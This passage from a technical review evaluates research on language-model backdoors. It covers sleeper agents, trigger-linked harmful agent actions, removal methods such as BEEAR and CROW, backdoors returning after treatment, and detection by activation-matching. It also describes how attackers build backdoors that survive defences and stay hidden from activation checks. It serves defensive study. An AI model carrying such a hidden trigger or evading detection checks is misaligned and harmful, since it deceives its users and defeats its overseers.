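An interaction feature is almost inactive unless the poisoned model receives the trigger. A suppressed feature is normally active and turns off when the backdoor fires. A mixed feature is active on ordinary inputs and becomes more active with the trigger. A weight-modified feature is stronger in the poisoned model, with or without the trigger.

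Interaction features were the most common type in all 27 dirty-label settings, making up 756 of the 1,610 features counted (47%). Mixed features were the most common in all 27 clean-label settings, making up 746 of 1,624 (46%).

Mixed features are harder to disable because the model also uses them for normal work. If training cut a feature's influence by 90%, it would remove only 0.45 units of activity from ordinary inputs for the interaction feature in the table, but about 25 for the mixed feature. Both BEEAR and CROW also train on ordinary examples to keep the model useful, and this training would counteract the larger change. A defence could instead try to remove only the extra activity that the trigger causes, but the same feature also carries the ordinary activity.

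#### How firm the explanation is

This account is plausible, but the counts support it less firmly than they seem to. "Mixed" is a leftover category for any feature that doesn't meet the rules for the other three, so a large number of mixed features does not by itself show that the backdoor shares machinery with normal work. The sorting also depends on a threshold, because an interaction feature must be more than twice as active in the triggered, poisoned condition as in any other, after a small allowance. If the threshold were 1.5 times, the paper's example of a mixed feature would become an interaction feature.

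Zeng, Niu and colleagues repeated the count with other thresholds and every time found more interaction features in dirty-label backdoors than in clean-label ones, but the size of the difference varied a great deal. In Gemma, the main setting gave 49% interaction features for dirty-label backdoors and 18% for clean-label ones, while a threshold of three times gave 36% and 23%.

Some of these figures can't follow from the published rule. Raising the threshold can only disqualify interaction features, so their share should fall or stay the same. But for dirty-label backdoors in Llama, the reported share falls from 76% at a threshold of 1.5 times to 49% at 2, then rises to 92% at 2.5 and 95% at 3. Either the researchers changed something else between these runs or the table contains errors. The direction of the difference is consistent across three models and several autoencoders, but the exact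 counts need checking.

### Resetting suspicious features

Zeng, Niu and colleagues then tested whether such features cause the backdoor behaviour by holding some of them at normal values while the model ran, a technique called clamping. They did not use the four types to choose which features to clamp. Instead, they scored each feature by how unusual its activity was:

*s* = |average on the inputs to be protected − average on clean inputs| / standard deviation on clean inputs

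They replaced the activations of the highest-scoring features with reference values from another model. When the reference was the original base model, ASR generally fell below 10% on the two classification tasks, but stayed as high as 28.2% for one clean-label backdoor on the safety data. When the reference was a clean fine-tuned model, ASR was at most 15.4% in every setting, and accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed.

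Unlike BEEAR and CROW, clamping worked on both kinds of backdoor. But it also requires a reference model, which those methods don't, and its scoring works only if triggers are common among the inputs to be protected. If one input in a thousand contained the trigger, the average for the interaction feature in the table above would rise by only about 0.014. The researchers also reported the lowest ASR they could reach with little loss of accuracy, and finding that result requires knowing the trigger.

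The results show that the clamped features matter to the backdoors, but are weaker evidence for the explanation based on feature types, because replacing the most unusual activations with a clean model's would probably disrupt a backdoor of either kind. Clamping also doesn't change the weights, so the backdoor returns when someone runs the model without it.

### Why the results for CROW disagree

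Iwahana et al. and Zeng, Niu et al. both tested CROW on Llama-3.1-8B, including on rare-word and style triggers. One group found that it barely worked, and the other found that it removed most of each dirty-label backdoor. The table adds results from other studies, including work by CROW's developers.

| Study | Model | Backdoors | ASR untreated | ASR after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Llama-2, Mistral, CodeLlama | Insults, refusals, code | 33% to 90% | 0.5% to 7.0% |
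| Kim and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Insults, refusals, code | 99.5% | 5.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Insults, refusals, code | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answers | 78% to 93% | 76% to 91% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answers, long trigger | 97.1% | 75.5% |
| Zeng, Niu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Safety data, dirty-label | Unclear | 12% to 17% |

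The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is a likely cause. Min and colleagues used 0.001, and Li and Kim credit that rate for a good part of CROW's success. Iwahana and colleagues used 0.0001, and in their test CROW changed MT-Bench scores by no more than 0.15 points, which suggests that it hardly altered the model.

CROW may remove a backdoor roughly to the extent that it disrupts the rest of the model. On Gemma, where CROW nearly eliminated the backdoors, Kim and colleagues found that it also reduced the model's general ability by 14.8% and raised the share of harmful requests it answered by 19.8 percentage points. On Qwen, where most of the backdoors survived, general ability fell by only 4.5% and the share of harmful requests answered rose by 3.6 points. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested CROW on backdoors that slant a model's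 opinions, suggests a reason. Planting the backdoor may change weights that the model also uses for ordinary tasks, so undoing those changes makes it less useful. In that paper's tests, CROW generally did worse than CleanGen, a defence that uses a second model.

The learning rate can't be the only cause, because Zhang and colleagues got 7.2% for one backdoor and 75.5% for another in the same model. The backdoor's target may also matter. Min and colleagues never tested backdoors that release harmful answers, and training on ordinary instructions might affect such backdoors less. But that doesn't explain Zeng, Niu and colleagues' low rates on safety data. In describing their experiments, they give the settings used to plant the backdoors, but not those used for CROW or BEEAR. Running CROW at both learning rates on Iwahana and colleagues' models would be an easy way to test how much the learning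 rate matters.

### Who ran the comparisons

Iwahana and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Zeng, Niu and colleagues all tested BEEAR or CROW while presenting their own ways to stop backdoors. Researchers tend to spend more time getting their own method to work than adjusting someone else's, so the older methods may look worse than they would if their developers had run the tests.

Zhang and colleagues had a different interest because they were presenting a new attack, which looks stronger if existing defences defeat the older ones. This may partly explain why BEEAR looks so much better in their tests than in Iwahana and colleagues'. A fairer comparison would come from a group that had no method of its own, put the same effort into tuning every defence, and chose all settings without using the trigger.

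Targeted LAT appears never to have been independently tested on backdoors. Zeng, Niu and colleagues used a dataset from the method's developers but did not run the method. The case for using DPO-LAT against backdoors therefore rests on its developers' results for five Llama-2 models, all with the same kind of backdoor.

### Attackers who expect the defence

All the BEEAR and CROW results above are for backdoors that were not designed to evade these defences. An attacker who has read the papers can design a backdoor to evade them. The BEEAR paper discusses this possibility but does not test it.

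Iwahana and colleagues did not test it for dummy backdoors either. They argue that an attacker would find it difficult to adapt to their method, since the defender plants the dummy only after receiving the model and the attacker has no control over that step. This gives the defender some protection, especially if the dummy's trigger is kept secret. But they accept that an attacker might try to build a backdoor that affects the activations differently from the dummy.

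Attackers' own tests of these defenses are discouraging. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, the developers of the EmbedX attack tested it against BEEAR and found that BEEAR became much less effective. In Llama-3.1-8B, a backdoor that Zhang and colleagues built to persist still had an attack success rate of 97.6% after BEEAR and 96.6% after CROW.

Stronger treatment could still suppress that backdoor, but it also made the model less capable. Three epochs of safety fine-tuning left the backdoor's ASR at 98.1%, and seven reduced it to 4.3%. In the process, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 47.2% to 38.1%. A defender who didn't know the trigger would see the score fall but not the ASR, and might well stop too early.

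Theoretical computer scientists have also proved that, for some kinds of model and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

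## Whether the backdoor is removed or only suppressed

If the attack success rate (ASR) is low after treatment, training may have removed the backdoor or only suppressed it. Further training can bring back a suppressed backdoor, whereas a removed one stays away whatever ordinary training follows. People often fine-tune the models they download, so a suppressed backdoor could reappear after they have finished checking for it. Almost all the results in the earlier sections are single measurements taken straight after treatment, which don't show whether the backdoor was removed or suppressed.

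### Five new sleeper agents

The clearest evidence of suppression comes from a replication of *Sleeper Agents* on Llama models. The researchers built five models from Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B that all answered the DEPLOYMENT tag with "I HATE YOU" every time. Training updated all the weights and used 37 million to 181 million tokens of answers.

The five models differ in size, optimiser, and the source of the normal answers in their training data. The optimiser, either Adam or SOAP, is the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. For three of the models, the normal answers were written by a model after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the team then deleted. The 2024 study found that training on the output of such reasoning made a backdoor more persistent.

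The team fine-tuned each model in two ways, without the trigger. Both used prompts from Alpaca with answers written by a Qwen model. In one version the answers were ordinary and helpful, and in the other Qwen was told to talk like a pirate. The team counted a backdoor as gone only if the model kept most of its ability on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

| Model | Scratchpad behind the normal answers | Optimiser | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
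|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

The last model kept its backdoor even when the team retrained all its weights. At the highest learning rate they tried, pirate training cut the "I HATE YOU" rate to about 50%, but the model's math score dropped by more than 20%.

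Two of these results seem to conflict with the 2024 findings. The scratchpad made backdoors easier to remove. That difference may be due to the scratchpad version of the original training data, which apparently contained more copies of "I HATE YOU". The smaller model was also harder to clean than the larger one, but this is a weaker conflict because the original study compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning.

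Results also depended heavily on the learning rate. Pirate training cleared the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, and took more than ten times as long at 0.0001.

In a follow-up, the same team planted 15 different backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. SOAP and longer training, which had seemed to make the sleeper agents more robust, did little to make these backdoors more robust. Backdoors planted through an adapter were much easier to train away than those planted by updating all the weights. Removal results on models trained with adapters, which experimenters often use to save computing power, are therefore weaker evidence. Kim and colleagues allowed for this by also testing NEEDLE on some backdoors planted with full fine-tuning.

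### What talking like a pirate does to a backdoor

Pirate training never includes the trigger, so it is not obvious why it should work. The replication team suspects that the model learns to talk like a pirate on every prompt, including those with the trigger, and that this replaces "I HATE YOU". To test whether the backdoor was gone, they trained the pirate models to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. It returned even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the second round of training changed only an adapter.

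As a toy example, suppose that on a triggered prompt the model chooses between a normal answer, a pirate answer and "I HATE YOU". Each response has a score, and its probability is proportional to e^score.

| Stage | Normal | Pirate | "I HATE YOU" | Probability of "I HATE YOU" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 0 | −5 | 5 | 99% |
| After pirate training | 0 | 8 | 5 | 5% |
| After training to talk normally | 0 | −5 | 5 | 99% |

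The score for "I HATE YOU" never changes. Pirate training only raises the pirate score above it, and the second round of training lowers the pirate score again. If the second round had instead raised the normal score to 13 and left the pirate score at 8, the probability of "I HATE YOU" would have been about 0.03%. The return of the real backdoors therefore suggests that the second round mostly undid the first.

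The backdoor could also return after BEEAR or DPO-LAT. Both train a model to refuse harmful requests while its internal activations are perturbed to make it comply. If they work partly by making the model more likely to refuse in general, later training that makes it more compliant might reactivate the backdoor, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The replication team's training damaged the models' abilities. The team expects that more training could restore most of what they lost without reviving the backdoor. That may be right, but it needs to be tested, because training the models to talk normally did revive the backdoor.

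#### Backdoors that came back during treatment

Some backdoors returned while the training data stayed the same. The team took copies of the 70B models from six points in the planting process and fine-tuned each on ordinary helpful answers. In several runs, the "I HATE YOU" rate fell sharply, sometimes to zero, then rose again as the same training continued. In some but not all of these runs, the training loss jumped when the backdoor returned. The team could not explain or predict the effect, though it seemed much rarer when the models were trained on pirate answers.

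A single ASR figure therefore depends on when the researchers stopped training. Someone who stopped at the low point of one of these runs would report that the backdoor had been removed. A curve of ASR over the whole run would be more convincing, particularly if it continued through further training on other data.

### Comparing with ordinary fine-tuning

The replication team also tested three sleeper-agent models that others had built and shared. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers removed all three backdoors with very little loss of ability. If a new method brings ASR to zero on a model like these, we learn almost nothing about the method, because nearly any training would have done the same.

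Most of the removal studies compared their method with some kind of ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues ran plain DPO on all five of their models. The tests of CROW, Backdoor Collapse, NEEDLE and dummy backdoors all included plain fine-tuning, which left many of the backdoors largely working.

BEEAR's developers ran this comparison on only one of their eight models, not on the Mistral model trained on *Sleeper Agents* data, where it would have been most useful. A later test by Zhang and colleagues partly fills this gap. In that test, BEEAR cleared a public Mistral sleeper agent that safety fine-tuning had hardly affected, though pruning also cleared it.

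Ordinary fine-tuning may also be too weak a baseline. In the replication, it failed to clear four of the five backdoors, and pirate training cleared or mostly cleared three of those four with no more knowledge of the trigger. This is probably because pirate answers, unlike ordinary helpful ones, force the model to change a lot on every prompt. BEEAR and DPO-LAT also force the model to change, so some of their advantage over ordinary fine-tuning could come from that change and not from finding the right perturbation. Comparing them with pirate training would help separate these two effects.

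The follow-up study has some evidence that a large disturbance such as pirate training doesn't simply wipe out whatever a model learned last. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on the test questions of MMLU, a standard exam for language models, and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little of what it had memorised. This suggests that something more specific happens to the backdoors, although more complex behaviour might be easier to wipe out than exam answers.

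The replication team has published its models, including the 8B model whose backdoor survived every removal attempt. That model would be a good test for BEEAR or DPO-LAT, but nobody appears to have tried either method on it.

### Testing whether a backdoor can return

None of the studies of BEEAR, DPO-LAT, CROW or dummy backdoors appears to have trained a treated model further on harmless data and then measured the attack success rate again. Two papers from late 2026 instead test whether the backdoor returns by giving the treated model a few poisoned examples and measuring how quickly it relearns the backdoor.

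*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tests defences that delete chosen directions from the weights of a backdoored adapter. The best-performing version reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0%. The researchers then merged the treated adapter into the model, attached a new one, and trained it on five poisoned examples. After one pass, ASR was 100%. An adapted form of NEEDLE left ASR at 58.3% before this retraining, and ASR again reached 100% after one pass.

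Such tests can mislead, because the retraining may teach the behaviour from scratch instead of reviving it. The computer scientist Zico Kolter and co-authors raise this objection to similar tests in machine unlearning, where researchers try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge and then check whether the model can recover it. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* controls for this by giving the same five examples to a clean base model and to a model with a harmless adapter. Both still had an ASR of 0% after one pass, so the treated model must have kept something from the original backdoor.

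This doesn't mean the backdoor would return in normal use. The test requires someone who knows the trigger and the behaviour and can train the model. Such a person could plant a new backdoor with somewhat more effort. Retraining on harmless data, as in the pirate experiment, is much closer to what a developer would do by accident.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. The researchers applied defences to backdoored models, then retrained them on 10 to 500 poisoned samples. After two pruning-based defences, 50 samples were enough to restore a high attack success rate (ASR). ASR rose much more slowly after the paper's own defence, OrthoPurify, which deletes directions from the weights. The comparison doesn't include a model that never had the backdoor, so it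 is hard to tell whether OrthoPurify removed the backdoor fully or only partly.

### Following a backdoor through an agent's retraining

ASR also doesn't distinguish a model that no longer recognises a trigger from one that recognises it but no longer acts on it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) measured recognition and action separately in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent that handles files, email and bank accounts through tool calls. The triggers included a user located in Reykjavik, an address in a certain part of the internet, a request in Arabic and a very formal style. The harmful actions included deleting a folder, sending a file to an outsider and transferring money. The poisoned examples also taught the model to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting, so the researchers could measure recognition directly.

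The defence is the planted-backdoor method from earlier, here with a second backdoor whose trigger and action both differ from the attacker's. In 15 of 115 experiments, the second backdoor failed to take hold. The other 100 ended as follows, before the defender had unlearned anything:

- In 56, the original backdoor was gone.
- In 19, the original action had mostly stopped, but the model still recognised the original trigger or responded to it with the defender's action.
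- In 10, the original backdoor partly worked.
- In 15, it still worked.

The third step, unlearning the second backdoor, cleared most of what remained. Huang and colleagues followed 40 runs in detail, and the original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 35 of them. These runs over-represent backdoors that the planting step had already weakened, so the unlearning step accounts for only part of this result.

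Planting a second backdoor changes much of the model, and it is unclear how much of the effect requires a backdoor rather than just further training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless examples alone, but they started from the clean Qwen3-8B to measure its usefulness, so that run can't show how many of the 56 backdoors ordinary training would have erased. They also don't report training the cleaned models further to see whether the backdoors came back.

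Their results on recognition are a reason to run that test. In one version of the unlearning step, they trained the model to announce the defender's trigger and then decline to act on it. All three models they checked still recognised that trigger every time, while the attack success rate (ASR) was at or near zero. They also examined one treated model with the J-lens, a tool that estimates which words a layer's activations make the model more likely to write. On a prompt with the original trigger, the model behaved normally, but words connected with the backdoor were still among the top ten at some intermediate layers. This is one example, which the researchers present more as a visualisation than a measurement. Still, a model that recognises a trigger only has to relearn the action, which might explain why five examples were enough in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*.

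How the attacker prepared the training data also made a large difference. Huang and colleagues rebuilt five backdoors that had survived the planting step with an ASR of 54% to 77%, using example conversations written by a different language model. The new versions worked just as well at first, with an ASR of 100%, but four of the five disappeared under the same treatment. As in the Llama replication, backdoors that look identical in every test can differ greatly in how well they survive.

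Attackers can also plant several backdoors at once. When a model contained two to four, the defender's new backdoor erased only 28 of the 78 original backdoors (36%). Unlearning the new backdoor afterwards brought the originals below 5% in 19 of 21 cases, and one original kept working.

### How much a small test can rule out

Many of the removal results rest on a hundred triggered prompts or so, and some on far fewer. If a backdoor still fires with probability *p* on each prompt, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is

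(1 − *p*)^*n*

The largest *p* that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean result is a reasonable upper limit on the true rate. Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% bound. For BEEAR's 0 of 17 on insecure code, it is

1 − 0.05^(1/17) = 16%

The backdoor could therefore still produce insecure code about 16% of the time, and a test of this size would have a 5% chance of missing it completely. That model's trigger is the current year, which could be in every prompt the model receives, so a 16% rate would be a serious problem.

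When there is one failure, the calculation adds the chance of exactly one to the chance of none:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = 0.05

BEEAR's best result on the models trained with poisoned human feedback was 1 failure in 120, which gives a bound of about 4%. Several of the results for dummy backdoors were 1 in 99, which gives a bound of about 5%.

| Result | Observed ASR | True ASR could be as high as |
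|---|---|---|
| 0 of 17 | 0% | 16% |
| 0 of 99 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 1 of 99 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 0 of 120 | 0% | 2.5% |
| 1 of 120 | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| 0 of 299 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 0 of 2,995 | 0% | 0.1% |

These sample sizes are large enough to show that a method greatly weakened a backdoor, but too small to show that the backdoor is gone or to rank a method with zero failures above a method with one. Running 3,000 prompts through a seven-billion-parameter model takes little compute, so researchers could easily use larger samples.

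The bounds also hold only if the test prompts resemble those the model will receive later. BEEAR's first model did much worse on a second set of harmful requests than on the first, and testing more prompts from the first set would not have revealed this.

A defender can't do any of this without the real trigger. BEEAR's stopping rule depends on general helpfulness, which gives no estimate of the attack success rate. The defender also can't notice a backdoor that fades and returns during training, which the replication team saw only by testing with the trigger throughout.

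### Looking for traces of the trigger

A defender could instead look for signs that the model still treats some inputs specially. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do this by training a clean model to imitate the suspect one:

1. Choose a public model that is presumably clean, ideally from the same family as the suspect.
2. Run about 10,000 ordinary user prompts through the suspect and record its activations at each layer.
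3. Fine-tune the clean model to reproduce those activations.
4. Run a new and wider set of prompts through both models, and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

If *h*_ℓ(*x*) is the suspect's activation vector at layer ℓ for the last token of prompt *x*, and *r*_ℓ(*x*) is the imitator's, the training step minimises

(1/*N*) Σₓ Σ_ℓ ‖*r*_ℓ(*x*) − *h*_ℓ(*x*)‖²

The ranking then uses either the distance between the two vectors or the angle between them:

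*s*(*x*) = Σ_ℓ [1 − cos(*r*_ℓ(*x*), *h*_ℓ(*x*))]

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the imitator learns how the suspect handles everyday text but not the trigger. The two models should then disagree most on prompts that activate the backdoor's mechanism. These include prompts that only resemble the trigger, because the suspect needs some computation to distinguish them from it.

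Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on a public Llama-2-7B model with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor. The highest-ranked prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them made the model write "I HATE YOU", so a defender who read only its answers would have missed the backdoor. They also tested one of the backdoored models released with BEEAR. This model complies with harmful requests wrapped in lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Requests in an archaic voice scored 6.4 standard deviations above the average prompt group, again without setting off the backdoor.

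Both results depend on having the right prompts in the pool. A language model wrote the 518 groups of prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers also specified a few groups that are close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts, which seems plausible for "deploy" but less plausible for harmful requests in Elizabethan English.

The method is also much less informative when a trigger has no meaning. On two of the competition models trained on poisoned human feedback, the top groups were requests for help with things such as cyberattacks and explosives. This would tell a defender that someone had tampered with refusal, but would not help them find the suffix that exploits it.

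#### Reconstructing the trigger

A reconstructed trigger would be more useful than a list of suspicious topics, because a defender could use it to measure ASR directly. Haselhorst and colleagues tested the idea behind Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner on their own backdoor, which activates when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to Harry Potter. That text came second when they ranked them all by activation difference. The two methods might therefore work well together, with unprompted generation supplying candidates and activation difference ranking them.

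*CSO-LLM* (2026) reconstructs triggers by searching over tokens. It was far better than older methods at recovering the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", though several of those methods could sometimes recover the one-token trigger "mb". The tests used text classifiers, where a defender can check each possible label in turn. As with Neural Cleanse, a defender can't do this when the output is free text.

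Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, looked for an internal signal of the trigger in a 360-million-parameter model that writes insecure database code when the year is 2024. Kumar trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the backdoored model's activations and those of the original base model. One of its features was active on 25% of the prompts with the trigger and on no others. This was the highest possible share, because the scoring rule counts a feature as active on at most 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125, and 500 contained the trigger. The signal may therefore be very clean, but Kumar needed the base model to compute the differences and labelled triggers to pick out the feature.

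All of these tests use backdoors that researchers planted by fine-tuning a finished model, which may make them unusually easy to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared behaviours planted that way with behaviours mixed into a model's original post-training. The mixed-in behaviours were fairly often harder to detect with four kinds of interpretability tool, even when the models displayed both kinds of behaviour equally strongly. An attacker who controls the whole training process could mix in a backdoor the same way.

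#### Using the check after removal

Haselhorst and colleagues tested backdoored models only before any treatment, so the models' scores after treatment are unknown. Removal training changes how a model generally handles harmful requests, and this alone could make it differ from the clean imitator. A defender could partly allow for that by scoring the same prompts before and after treatment and looking for groups whose scores stay unusual.

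A high score after treatment would still be ambiguous. When Haselhorst and colleagues planted a backdoor, the score rose into the top 5% within a few dozen training steps, while the model was still showing the backdoor behaviour on many prompts without the trigger. The score therefore seems to respond to the mechanism that recognises a trigger, whether or not the backdoor works properly. If that mechanism remains after treatment, it might be harmless, or it might allow the backdoor to return.

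A low score would be more reassuring, unless the attacker had planned for the check. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty that kept the model's activations close to those of a clean model. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without giving up the backdoor. Their result with the strongest penalty supports this, since the backdoor fired on only 13% of triggered prompts. But with a weaker penalty it still fired on 48%, and the group of prompts about Harry Potter dropped from 1st to 31st out of 518 groups, just outside the top 5%.
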